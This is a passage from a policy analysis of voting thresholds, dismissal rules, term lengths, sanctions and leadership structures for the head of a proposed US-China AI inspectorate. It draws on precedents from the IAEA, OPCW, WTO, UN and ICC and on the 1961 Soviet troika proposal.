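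These contests show that the United States could not simply install its preferred candidate. They are weaker evidence that a two-thirds rule resists great powers, since the American-backed candidate eventually won both times. They also provide little evidence about joint pressure, because in neither contest did the United States and China unite against a candidate whom most of the Board wanted.

A two-thirds rule also matters less if the powers can influence who sits on the Board. In a debate recorded in the IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991), the Philippines complained that all the directors-general had come from two Western countries. Its delegate said that the Board had no official veto, but that some members held designated seats that were permanent in practice and gave them a "prospective veto" over major decisions. Most governments consulted did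 not want to tie the Board to a fixed policy in advance. The next three heads came from Egypt, Japan and Argentina, so the designated members did not keep the post for the West. But in the 35-seat example, two more allies would let either power block a head alone. Negotiators should therefore pay as much attention to how states win seats as to the voting threshold.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a director-general and the conference of all members makes the appointment. The Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its 41 members, so a recommendation needs 28 votes, and 14 members can block it by voting against, abstaining or staying away. The conference tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it waits 24 hours and then decides by two-thirds of those present and voting.

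If the imagined Board adopted the OPCW Council's way of counting, a candidate would always need 24 votes in favour. A power with nine allies could then block a candidate by persuading two of the other 25 members to abstain, whereas under the IAEA's method it would have to persuade six. The IAEA's method would therefore better protect an inspectorate against pressure from one power, but abstentions would make it easier for both powers together to install someone.

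The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty follows almost the same two-stage model for its organisation, the CTBTO. Its Executive Council would have 51 members, so 34 could recommend a head and 18 could block one. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has used this procedure. For now, a Preparatory Commission of the states that signed the treaty appoints an executive secretary to run its monitoring network.

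### The deadlock over the UN Secretary-General

The current search for a UN Secretary-General shows how vetoes can delay an appointment. Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. A candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The candidate then needs only a simple majority in the Assembly. The Council has never recommended more than one person, as Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026) explains, so the Assembly has had little to decide.

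The Council tests support in straw polls, in which members mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion expressed". In some rounds the permanent members use red ballots, which show how many of them oppose a candidate but not which ones.

By November 20, 2026, after nine polls, all eight candidates reportedly faced opposition from at least two permanent members, according to Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026). A tenth poll on November 30 did not settle the matter. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the main results:

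| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had more than the nine votes she needed and would also have won under the IAEA's two-thirds rule, so only the possible vetoes could have blocked her. The other three would have failed even without vetoes. States may vote differently in a non-binding poll than in a real election, so these figures do not prove that Grynspan would win a real election without vetoes.

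On December 4 the Council still had no candidate to recommend, and António Guterres was due to leave office on December 31. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said all 15 members wanted a decision before the end of the year, but the Council might need contingency plans. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, thought a vacancy was becoming more credible every day.

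Two vetoes can be enough to cause a deadlock, though an AI inspectorate in which only the United States and China had vetoes might reach agreement more easily than the UN Security Council, where five countries have them. In the 1981 selection of the UN secretary-general, China vetoed Kurt Waldheim of Austria, who wanted a third term, and the United States vetoed Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. The Council held 16 ballots in three weeks without choosing anyone. Its president then persuaded both men to step aside and devised the first straw poll, which showed that Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru was acceptable to all. Opposing vetoes can thus lead to a compromise, but they favor candidates to whom no veto-holder objects, and a good inspector may not be one of them.

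The 2026 race for UN Secretary-General also exposes an inspectorate to outside pressure. Rafael Grossi is running while still leading the IAEA, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto him. This is a conflict of interest even if it has not affected his reports. An AI treaty could avoid this conflict by barring the inspectorate's head from seeking another international office until some time after leaving.

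### How the United States emptied a trade court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gave unusually strong protection to the rulings of its Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes. Under a rule sometimes called reverse consensus, a ruling took effect unless every WTO member present agreed to reject it. The winning state was very unlikely to vote against a ruling in its favor, so no government could expect to block one.

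Appointments to the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body followed the organization's ordinary consensus rule, so one objection could block them. The body had seven seats with four-year terms, and needed three members to hear a case. From 2017 the United States refused to let the WTO begin filling vacancies. It complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its authority, missed its deadlines and treated its earlier decisions as binding. Other members disputed how serious these faults were, but under the consensus rule they could not outvote the United States. Two more terms ended in December 2019, leaving one member, too few to hear new appeals. That member left a year later.

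The blockage also weakened the lower panels that first heard disputes. A state that lost before a panel could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that could not sit. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeals process among themselves in 2020, but it did not bind the United States.

An AI agreement could repeat this mistake if it made findings almost impossible to suppress but let one power block the appointment of the people who produce them. The comparison is imperfect because an inspectorate's permanent staff could carry on for a time under an acting head, whereas an appeal needed three sitting members. But an acting head may lack the authority to confront a great power, and a government that dislikes the inspectorate's findings would have little reason to let the post be filled.

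### Search committees, shortlists and lotteries

An independent search committee can look for candidates and reject unqualified ones before governments vote. This removes some of the pressure on nominations, since a power could not put forward an official whose only merit was loyalty. The committee does not affect the final vote, however, and governments can ignore its advice. In 2020 a committee advised by experts gave the members of the International Criminal Court a shortlist of four candidates for chief prosecutor. The members asked for more names and in 2021 elected Karim Khan, who had not been on the shortlist.

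The committee would have more influence if the treaty applied the WTO's rule for rulings to appointments. Its nominee would take office unless two-thirds of the Board voted against. In the 35-seat example, the United States and Chinese blocs would need 24 votes to reject a nominee and would have only 20. Few other arrangements would prevent them from blocking a head together. The two countries would then try to influence who sat on the committee, so its members would have to be chosen by some means other than a vote the two blocs controlled. Outside bodies such as scientific academies could appoint them for staggered fixed terms. Governments might well refuse to give so much power to people they did not choose.

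A public shortlist makes it harder for governments to settle on an unknown candidate in private. Under the procedure on the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* page, candidates submit a CV, a vision statement and details of how they finance their campaigns, then answer questions from member states in a webcast session. A state can still block a strong candidate, but it may have to do so after the candidate's strengths are publicly known.

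The states that choose from the shortlist can still consider new candidates. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said in August that new candidates might appear if none of the current ones succeeded, according to The National's *Security Council holds second secret straw poll for next UN chief* (2026). Nusseibeh entered late and by December was one of the two candidates most diplomats were focusing on. A treaty could close the list on a fixed date, but it would then need another way to break a deadlock.

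Candidates may also depend on the governments that nominate them. Chile withdrew its nomination of its former president Michelle Bachelet in March 2026, but Brazil and Mexico had also nominated her, and she was still a candidate when Security Council Report (2026) listed the field in July. The IAEA's procedure in 2019 let any member nominate a citizen of another country (InDepthNews, 2019). An AI inspectorate could go further and accept applications without a nomination, so no government could end a candidacy by withdrawing its support.

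Secret ballots protect weaker states from retaliation. An American ally could promise to oppose a candidate and then vote for them without Washington finding out. On the 35-seat Board, this could defeat joint obstruction by the United States and China, but only if many allies did it. A candidate backed by all 15 unaligned members would also need the votes of nine of the blocs' 18 allies under a two-thirds rule, or three under a simple majority.

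Keeping individual votes secret takes some care. In the 2016 straw polls for Secretary-General, Council members used identical pens and folded each paper three times, and the president shredded the papers after every round. They voted on a separate paper for each candidate, because a full list of choices on one sheet might have revealed who filled it in. Totals still leak, and the results of the first poll in 2026 soon appeared online, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *UN Security Council conducts first straw poll* (2026). The United States could learn from a total that, for example, three allies had defected, but not which three.

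Secret voting also protects the powers. Nobody outside the Council can be sure which two permanent members opposed Grynspan in November, so neither has to defend its choice. An AI treaty could require the United States and China to vote openly and let every other country vote in secret. This would prevent the two powers from obstructing anonymously while still allowing their allies to defy them in private.

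A ban on American and Chinese candidates would remove the most direct form of control. Neither government could threaten the head's family at home, prosecute the head as a citizen, or promise the head a job to return to. The ban would also stop the two powers from fighting over whose citizen got the post. The UN has followed a similar custom, and no citizen of a permanent Security Council member has ever been Secretary-General.

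If American and Chinese nationals were barred from the post, the two governments could still back a compliant candidate from a third country. The ban would also exclude many of the people who know most about advanced AI. It would miss some close ties, since a Canadian who had spent 15 years at an American AI company could apply but an American academic with no such ties could not. Extending the ban to recent employees of inspected companies would deal with that case but further reduce the number of candidates.

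A lottery among qualified finalists removes the bargaining over the final choice. No government can promise anyone the job, and the winner doesn't owe it to any of them. The Coptic Orthodox Church chooses its pope this way, by drawing one of three finalists' names. For an inspectorate, the difficulty is choosing the finalists. If each one needed a two-thirds vote of the Board, the two blocs could keep the list empty.

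A better version would start with seven names from a search committee, let the United States and China strike out one each, and choose the head at random from the other five. Each power could exclude the person it most feared, but neither could prevent an appointment. If the two worked together, they could remove the two most independent candidates but would still have to accept a random choice from the rest. If they had also influenced the committee, and three of those five were compliant, they would have a 60% chance of getting a compliant head. A lottery also gives up the chance to choose the best finalist, so it makes sense only if all seven could do the job well.

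### Would a head whom one power rejects get access?

Supporters of a veto can reply that inspectors depend on access, and that a government may refuse it to a head it has opposed. The case of Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, lends this some support. When the Security Council could not agree on a recommendation in 1950, the General Assembly voted 46 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to extend Lie's term by three years without one. According to Security Council Report, the Soviet Union called the extension illegal. It then refused to deal with Lie, who resigned before the three years were over.

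The comparison between Trygve Lie and a chief inspector is weak in one respect, because a diplomat can do little if one side refuses to talk to him, while an inspectorate would have a right of access under the treaty, whoever led it. The Soviet quarrel with Lie also began before the vote to extend his term, when he supported the UN's military action in Korea. A Secretary-General chosen by consensus might have met the same hostility for doing so. Iran likewise cut its cooperation with the IAEA after military strikes on its nuclear sites, and there is little reason to think a different director-general would have kept inspectors there.

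A government that is willing to shut out inspectors because it dislikes their head may also shut them out because it dislikes a finding. A veto over the appointment would then secure access only while the government liked the findings. Refusing access is also more politically damaging than vetoing a candidate, because other states can see the refusal and call it a breach of the treaty. A veto is legal and, in a secret ballot, may even be anonymous.

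The argument for giving each power a say in the appointment is much stronger when the agreement begins, because neither is likely to sign a treaty that might put a declared opponent in charge of inspecting its laboratories. Negotiators could meet this concern by naming the first head in the treaty, so that each power accepted that person by signing. For later appointments, each power could have the right to object once, with written reasons, and two-thirds of the other 33 Board members could overrule it. If only the United States objected and its nine allies supported it, the other 24 members would have two votes more than the 22 needed to overrule it. If China also objected to the same person and its allies followed, only 15 votes would remain, and the objections would stand.

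## Dismissal, renewal and vacancies

Strict rules for appointing the head, including a fair vote, achieve little if a few governments can end the term early, refuse a second one, or keep the post empty after the head leaves.

Under dismissal at will, the members can vote the head out without giving a reason, as the recall power in the MIRI draft allows. Removal for cause limits them to grounds listed in the treaty, such as fraud, and someone has to prove the charge. Non-renewal means the members let the head's term expire without granting another. In a forced resignation, the head formally chooses to leave, but only because a government has threatened the head or the organisation. Neither non-renewal nor forced resignation requires a dismissal vote, so governments can still use both if the treaty regulates only dismissal.

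### Counting the votes to remove a head

On the 35-member Board from the voting examples, the United States, China and their allies hold 20 votes, and the other 15 members are unaligned. Those 20 votes are enough to dismiss a head by simple majority, which takes 18, but are four short of two-thirds and eight short of four-fifths.

This assumes that the threshold is a share of all 35 members. If the Board counts only votes for and against, and the 15 unaligned members abstain, the blocs' 20 votes are unanimous and are enough to dismiss the head under any threshold. Fewer abstentions can also be enough.

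| Threshold | Votes needed, counting all 35 members | Result for the blocs' 20 votes | Members who can save the head by not voting for removal | Unaligned abstentions the blocs need if only votes cast count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 18 | Head removed | 18 | None |
| Two-thirds | 24 | 4 short | 12 | 5 |
| Four-fifths | 28 | 8 short | 8 | 10 |

José Bustani lost his post as head of the OPCW because its two governing bodies counted votes differently. In March 2002 an American motion calling on him to resign failed in the Executive Council, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions, because it needed two-thirds of all 41 members. A month later the conference of all members, which counted only votes for and against, dismissed him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions.

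The 48 votes to dismiss Bustani came from only a third of the OPCW's 145 members. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not say how to remove a director-general (Brugger, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, 2002), so the conference used its ordinary rule for important decisions. Bustani's assistant had argued that dismissal required two-thirds of the whole membership, which would have been 97 votes (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General*, 2002). An AI treaty should specify the required majority in advance, because abstaining is the easiest choice for a government that wants to offend nobody.

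A very high threshold, however, would let one bloc protect a head it had captured. Under a four-fifths rule, any eight members can block a dismissal, and each bloc has ten. China's bloc could therefore keep its preferred head in office even if every other member voted for dismissal. Under a two-thirds rule it would need 12 votes, two more than it has. Two-thirds of all members is the better threshold for this Board, because the two blocs together cannot dismiss a head and neither bloc alone can block a dismissal.

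The blocs would still need to win over only four unaligned members. In 2002 Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to pay some states' overdue contributions in return for their votes. The State Department denied the allegation, but several states reportedly paid their overdue contributions in the last days or hours before the vote, which allowed them to take part.

### Grounds, panels and pending reports

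The United States gave other governments a paper with about thirty complaints against Bustani, but the conference's decision cited only a "lack of confidence" in him. The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, found the reasons "extremely vague" and set the decision aside. It held that unlimited discretion to dismiss a head would expose officials to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the head had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

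The tribunal's judgment is a strong legal argument for allowing removal only for cause, but it came in July 2003, fifteen months after the vote and too late to protect the office. Bustani had not asked for his job back. He received the pay he would have earned until May 2005, less what the OPCW had already paid him on leaving, and €50,000 in damages. The OPCW had to pay, so the United States bore at most 22% of the cost, its share of the budget. A treaty could protect the head better by delaying any dismissal until a tribunal had reviewed it, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days for the review.

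Douglas Scott, who led a Canadian arms control group, suggested in 2002 that a director-general might deserve dismissal for corruption, for exceeding the legal powers of the office, or for disregarding directions from the member states. The last ground would be dangerous in an AI inspectorate, because a Board majority could order the head to withhold a finding about an American data centre, then dismiss the head for refusing. The treaty would have to exclude any direction about the content or timing of a technical finding.

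Incompetence is harder to handle as a ground for dismissal. The United States complained that the OPCW was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections, and Bustani blamed underfunding. Trevor Findlay, who directed the verification research group VERTIC, thought the American campaign against Bustani was clumsy but saw faults in the organisation's management and transparency. A suitable ground might be persistent failure to carry out inspections that the budget allows, with outside auditors deciding whether the funding was sufficient.

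Before the members voted, an independent panel could decide whether a listed ground for dismissal had been proved. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tried a weaker version of this in 2026 with its prosecutor, Karim Khan. A member of his staff had accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. UN investigators examined the allegations, and three judges then advised on their findings. The judges unanimously concluded that the findings did not establish misconduct, though the judges could not determine the complainant's credibility, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC governing body to assess judges’ advice in Karim Khan misconduct case*.

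The panel's opinion was not binding. The bureau of the members' assembly voted 15 to 4, with 2 abstentions, to recommend setting it aside, and on July 24 the members removed Khan by 82 votes out of a possible 125. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the ICC, argues that the court's rules gave the bureau no power to override a panel that had found no misconduct. The assembly's president said that the bureau had fully respected the legal framework and Khan's right to due process (United Nations, *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*).

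Khan had sought arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and some of his supporters argued that those warrants were at stake. ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026) reports that the Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands rejected the idea that the vote was a political proxy. An outsider cannot easily settle the dispute, which is a reason to make such a panel's finding binding. An AI inspectorate would hold a removal vote only if its panel found a listed ground, and removal would still need two-thirds of all members. The ICC requires only a simple majority of its members, and 82 votes would have been two short of two-thirds. On the 35-seat Board, the ICC's threshold would let the two blocs dismiss anyone.

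A binding panel could also keep a guilty head in office because the evidence was poor. Laucci points out that the UN's disciplinary system requires "clear and convincing evidence", while the tribunal that hears ICC staff cases requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks the UN investigators did not adapt their methods to the stricter standard. A treaty should set one standard of proof for both the investigators and the panel, and let the panel question witnesses itself. It should also require the panel to be appointed before any complaint arises, by a method the two blocs do not control. The ICC's members adopted their procedure and appointed the judges in December 2025, when the investigation was already ending.

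If the inspectorate were about to report suspicious power readings from an American data centre, Washington might rush through the head's dismissal to stop the report. Negotiators could also require whoever takes over to issue any pending report by its original date, so that the dismissal would gain Washington little. This would be safer than forbidding removal while a report is pending, because an inspectorate with hundreds of sites would always have one pending, and a corrupt head could open new inquiries to stay in office.

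The panel should decide whether to suspend a head, and should set an end date for any suspension. Before the members removed Khan, he had been away from his office for fourteen months, first on leave and then, from June 2026, under suspension. Suspending a head can protect a complainant and the evidence, but if a simple majority of the Board could order it, the blocs could sideline a head whom they lacked the votes to dismiss.

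### One long term or two short ones

The blocs can deny the head a second term more easily than they can dismiss the head. Dismissal under the two-thirds rule needs 24 votes in favour, while 12 members can block a second term, as they can a first, by withholding support. They don't have to prove anything, and a tribunal is unlikely to award damages for a contract that expired.

The blocs may never have to carry out the threat, because a head who wants a second four-year term might delay an awkward finding in the third year without being asked. Renewal does not bring lasting protection. The OPCW's members renewed Bustani's appointment by acclamation in May 2000, with American support, and less than two years later the United States was trying to remove him.

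A single eight-year term would remove the threat of non-renewal and last as long as the two terms an OPCW head may serve. The ICC's prosecutor already serves a non-renewable nine-year term. The inspectorate's head may still hope for another job afterwards, so the limits on later employment would remain necessary.

A long term may leave members stuck with a bad choice. If they discover after a year that the head is timid or disorganised, but has done nothing listed as grounds for dismissal, they must wait seven more years under an eight-year term, instead of three under a four-year term. A long term also makes the appointment more valuable, so the powers may fight harder over it and leave the post empty for longer.

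Two short terms have another advantage over a single eight-year term. If the two powers installed a compliant head with the help of a few unaligned members, the other members could not dismiss that person, but any 12 of the 15 unaligned members could refuse a second term.

The choice therefore depends on which failure is more likely. The prospect of renewal puts pressure on every head who wants a second term, while a long term does harm only if the wrong person was chosen. If a search committee makes a bad choice fairly unlikely, one term of about six years seems the better compromise. It would cut the wait in the example from seven years to five.

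Another option is to renew the head by default for a second four-year term unless two-thirds of all members vote against it. The blocs would be four votes short of that threshold, while a broad majority could still remove an incompetent head at renewal without proving misconduct. But the unaligned members would lose their power to refuse a compliant head a second term.

### Who runs the inspectorate in the meantime

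When a head leaves before the members have chosen a successor, a deputy usually takes over. The deputy at the OPCW was John Gee, an Australian whom Bustani had earlier tried to remove. An American official told Brugger that the attempt to remove Gee was "the straw that broke the camel's back". Governments voting to dismiss Bustani therefore knew who would run the organisation the next day. A state that prefers the deputy to the head has a motive to create a vacancy and prolong it.

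Vacancies can last a long time even without deliberate obstruction. Khan's election took nearly 18 months, according to ABC News, and in September 2026 the ICC still had no timetable for replacing him. His two deputies have run the office since May 2025. The United States blocked the choice of a new WTO head in 2020 and dropped its opposition only after Joe Biden won the presidential election. Four deputies ran the organisation in the meantime. Third World Network reports that the new head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told the sitting deputies in her first month that she would not keep them.

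An acting head is weak for much the same reason. The members can end the job whenever they agree on a successor, and the acting head may want the permanent post or their old one back, both of which depend on people whom a finding might offend. If several deputies share the job, one who is reluctant to accuse a great power can delay the others. The two blocs can together block any successor, so they can prolong the vacancy for as long as the acting head suits them.

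A holdover clause keeps the outgoing head in office until a successor arrives. If the United States and China both dislike the outgoing head, stalling prolongs that person's tenure, so they have a reason to accept a reasonable candidate. But if they like the outgoing head, they can use their 20 votes to keep that person in office indefinitely. The clause therefore needs a time limit, after which a successor named in advance takes over.

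| Who serves until the members elect a successor | If both powers want the current head gone | If both powers want to keep the current head |
|---|---|---|
| A deputy | Stalling pays if the deputy is more compliant | Stalling does not keep the head in office |
| The outgoing head, with no time limit | Stalling keeps the head they dislike | Stalling keeps the head they like, indefinitely |
| The outgoing head for up to a year, then a named successor | Stalling delays the change and may bring in someone they also dislike | Stalling gains a year at most |

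The named successor should have a fixed term and the full powers of the office, to avoid the weakness of an acting head. But if the two powers know who the successor is, they may stall the appointment of a new head because they prefer that person. The inspectorate could avoid this by keeping a reserve list of three people approved by the search committee and drawing one by lot when the holdover period ends. If the members remove a head for cause, that head should not stay on under the holdover clause, and the draw would take place at once.

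### Forcing out an official without a vote

A government can also make a head's life so difficult that the head resigns or can no longer do the job. In 2002 the United States first quietly asked Brazil to help secure Bustani's departure, and sought a vote only when that failed. Its more recent campaign against the ICC has relied on personal sanctions.

President Trump signed the order behind these sanctions in February 2025. It freezes a listed person's US assets, forbids Americans to do business with that person, and bars the person from entering the country. By July 2026 the administration had used it against Khan and a dozen other ICC staff over investigations of Israeli officials and American military personnel. In August it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye of Senegal, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICC's 'deep concern'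 at fresh US sanctions* (2026). *General License No. 12* (2026), issued by the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, gave anyone covered by the rules until September 17 to wind up dealings with the newly listed people and required any payment to them to go into a blocked account.

The United States has tied some of these penalties to judges' votes. On December 18, 2025, the secretary of state announced sanctions on judges from Georgia and Mongolia. *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* (Rubio, 2025) noted that both had voted with the majority against an Israeli appeal three days earlier. An AI inspector who signed a finding against an American company could likewise be sanctioned for it.

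Rival powers can also punish the same official without coordinating. *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (Shelton, 2026) reports that Russia is the only other country to have sanctioned Akane. In 2021 China used similar measures against ten Europeans, including politicians and researchers, barring them and their families from entering the country.

The American sanctions affect officials outside the United States because foreign banks and technology companies do not want to lose American business. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and that banks in Britain had blocked his accounts. Microsoft denied having cut off its services to the court. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC, told Le Monde later that year that American companies had closed his accounts and that a hotel booking in France had been cancelled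 within hours. According to Laucci, the sanctions also prevented Khan from attending to defend himself when the members met in New York to consider his removal.

The judges have continued to rule against American wishes. Their December 2025 decision came ten months after the sanctions order, when several of their colleagues were already under sanctions. Three of the sanctioned judges are now suing the US government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

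The court as an institution may be easier to hurt. On October 9, 2026, the United States announced sanctions on the whole ICC. From April 7, 2027, they will punish companies and individuals that provide services to it. AFP's *US sanctions on ICC* (2026) describes them as a threat to cripple the court's operations, and the court was already trying to end its reliance on American technology. Its member states have played down the sanctions in public. But van den Berg's *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) reports that several diplomats have said in private that the members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states. Sanctions may thus lead governments to narrow an institution's mandate even when its officials do not give way.

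The comparison with an AI inspectorate is imperfect because the United States never joined the ICC. It objects to the court partly because it did not consent to the court's authority over its citizens, as Marc Weller explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026). An AI treaty would have American and Chinese consent, and could forbid its members to punish officials for their work. A government could still break that promise, and an inspectorate would be more vulnerable than a court to visa refusals, because its inspectors would need to enter data centres in the United States, while judges can hear cases from The Hague.

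Negotiators can reduce the damage from sanctions in advance. The inspectorate could pay its staff through a bank that does little business in either country, and keep its records on software that neither government can order a company to switch off. Any hearing on the head's removal should take place somewhere the head can travel to, or by video link. The treaty should also state that a member's sanctions on the head's travel or bank accounts do not by themselves make the head unfit for office. Otherwise a government could impose sanctions and then cite their effects as grounds for removal.

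## One head, two heads or three

A fair election rule may not reassure a power that fears a stranger running an organisation that can inspect its laboratories. One response is to appoint an American and a Chinese citizen to the top posts. The arrangements for doing this differ mainly in who can release a finding when the senior officials disagree.

A single head from a third country decides alone, within whatever limits the Board may lawfully set.

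An American and a Chinese co-head would share the office. If every finding needs both signatures, either co-head can block it. If one signature is enough, either can release a finding over the other's objection, and the inspectorate might issue two contradictory accounts of the same data centre.

A three-person directorate adds a member from a neutral country. If the directorate must be unanimous, each member has a veto. If two votes are enough, the neutral member settles every dispute between the American and the Chinese member, but those two can outvote the neutral member when they agree.

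A head from a third country could also have one deputy from the United States and one from China. The deputies would see the evidence and could object to a finding, but the head would decide.

| Arrangement | If only one power's official wants to stop a finding | If both powers' officials want to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Third-country head alone | No such official at the top | No such officials at the top |
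| Co-heads, both must sign | Finding stopped | Finding stopped |
| Co-heads, one signature is enough | The other co-head can release it | Finding stopped |
| Directorate, unanimous | Finding stopped | Finding stopped |
| Directorate, two votes are enough | The other two members can release it | Finding stopped |
| Third-country head with two advisory deputies | The head can release it | The head can release it |

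American and Chinese officials can stop a finding by acting together under any arrangement that gives them a share of the decision. A head from a third country avoids that problem but still depends on the Board, where both governments have votes and allies.

### The test-ban administrator

The closest precedent comes from the talks on ending nuclear tests that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held in Geneva from October 1958 to January 1962. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes the control organisation the three governments planned. Unlike the IAEA's safeguards, it was meant to apply to the great powers. The Western plan called for 160 to 170 monitoring posts with about 10,000 staff, more than twice the size of the UN Secretariat's staff at the time. A commission of states would supervise the organisation, and an administrator would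 run it day to day.

The Soviet Union at first wanted no administrator. It preferred each side to check the other, with the host country staffing the posts on its territory except for one or two foreign officers at each. By March 1959 it had accepted that an administrator might be necessary, after the Western governments agreed that the administrator would be subordinate to the commission and that all three powers would have to approve the appointment. The negotiators later agreed that the administrator should not represent any side, which they took to mean that the administrator would probably come from an "uncommitted" country, one allied with neither bloc.

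They also came close to agreeing on deputies. In December 1959 the Soviet Union asked for two, one from each side, who would help prepare questions for the administrator to decide. The Western governments disliked putting national representatives into an international staff, but they also worried that the administrator's post might fall vacant. They wanted the administrator to stay on until a successor arrived. The Soviet Union refused, because it had bitterly opposed the extension of Trygve Lie's term at the UN. A senior deputy whose term overlapped with the administrator's was an acceptable substitute.

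In July 1960 the three governments agreed on five deputies, two from each side and a first deputy from an uncommitted state. They still disagreed about who would choose them. The Western governments wanted the administrator to have a say, while the Soviet Union wanted the commission to appoint them.

The Soviet Union abandoned this compromise on March 21, 1961, when the talks resumed after John F. Kennedy became president. Before the Western delegates could present their new concessions, the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, proposed replacing the administrator with a council of three, with one member each for the Soviet side, the Western side and the neutral states. Western delegates asked whether the council would vote and whether it would have to be unanimous. Tsarapkin said only that its members would "act in agreement".

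American officials concluded that each member would have a veto. Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, wrote in a memorandum reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* that the proposal would in effect nullify independent inspection. He also feared that the same model would spread to any later general disarmament agreement.

### Why the Soviet Union changed its mind

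Tsarapkin justified the council by pointing to Soviet experience in other international organisations. He mainly meant the UN's operation in the Congo. In July 1960 the Congo's prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, asked for UN troops after Belgium, the former colonial power, sent soldiers back into the country. The Security Council authorised the operation with Soviet support, and the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden, directed it. That September, during a power struggle between Lumumba and the Congolese president, UN officials closed the main airports and the capital's radio station. They said this was to prevent violence, but the closures hurt Lumumba, who needed both to rally his supporters. His opponents murdered him in January 1961.

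The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, held Hammarskjöld responsible for the murder in *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (1961), which dates from a month before the Geneva proposal. He saw a deeper fault in the UN's structure, under which he expected any successor to serve the same Western powers. TIME quoted Tsarapkin as saying that his country was "never again going to be caught with a neutral".

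American negotiators were not sure that this was the real motive. Three days after the proposal, their ambassador in Geneva, Arthur Dean, offered five guesses in *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*. The Soviet Union might have wanted to provoke the United States into ending the talks, to extract concessions on inspections, or to merge the talks into wider disarmament negotiations. It might have feared that a single administrator would set a precedent for those negotiations. Or it might have felt awkward about accepting a single administrator in Geneva while attacking a single Secretary-General in New York.

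Dean planned to reply that Moscow already had all the protection it needed, because the West was now offering it parity on the supervising commission. Each side would have four of the commission's 11 members, and uncommitted states would have three. The Soviet Union accepted these numbers in April but still insisted on the three-member council.

Dean's reply was only partly convincing. Parity would have stopped a Western majority from giving the administrator hostile orders. But the quarrel over the Congo was about how an official carried out a mandate that the Soviet Union had approved. With four votes out of 11, the Soviet side would have needed help from uncommitted states to restrain an administrator.

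To meet this concern, the United States proposed on August 30, 1961, that any seven members of the commission be able to dismiss the administrator. Each side had four votes, so it could have dismissed the administrator on its own initiative only with the votes of all three uncommitted members. But the two sides together had eight votes, so they could have dismissed an administrator whom every uncommitted member supported. The negotiators never discussed the proposal, because the Soviet Union announced that evening that it would resume nuclear tests.

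### Did the dispute sink the talks?

The United States would not accept the three-member council, so no treaty was possible while the Soviet Union insisted on it. But the proposal was probably not the main reason the talks failed. The two sides were also far apart on inspections. In May 1961 the United States offered to limit visits to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union to between 12 and 20 a year, depending on the number of earthquakes and similar events. Khrushchev told Kennedy in June that more than three would amount to spying. The Soviet Union also objected that France, an American ally outside the talks, was still testing.

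Soviet negotiators were conceding little by then. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a report of April 21 in which the American delegation said the Soviets had not moved "in even the most minute particular". This was slightly exaggerated, since they had accepted the commission's new composition two weeks earlier. Experts estimated that the tests the Soviet Union began in September had taken at least six months to prepare, and probably a year. Jacobson and Stein infer that preparations had begun by the time Tsarapkin made his proposal, although the final decision to test could have come later.

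The council also appeared to be a bargaining position. In a note he gave Kennedy in June, Khrushchev implied that he would drop it if the two countries settled the test ban and general disarmament together. Jacobson and Stein doubt that the control organisation had been the chief obstacle in mid-1960, when both sides were still compromising on it.

The governments never settled who should run the organisation, because they ended up not creating one. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed that each country rely on its own means of detection. The 1963 treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, has no inspectorate. An AI agreement could not rely on national detection as easily, because a country would struggle to detect a rival's training run from abroad.

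### Khrushchev's three Secretaries-General

The Geneva council copied the "troika" plan that Khrushchev put to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 1960. He wanted to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each for the Western, socialist and neutral states.

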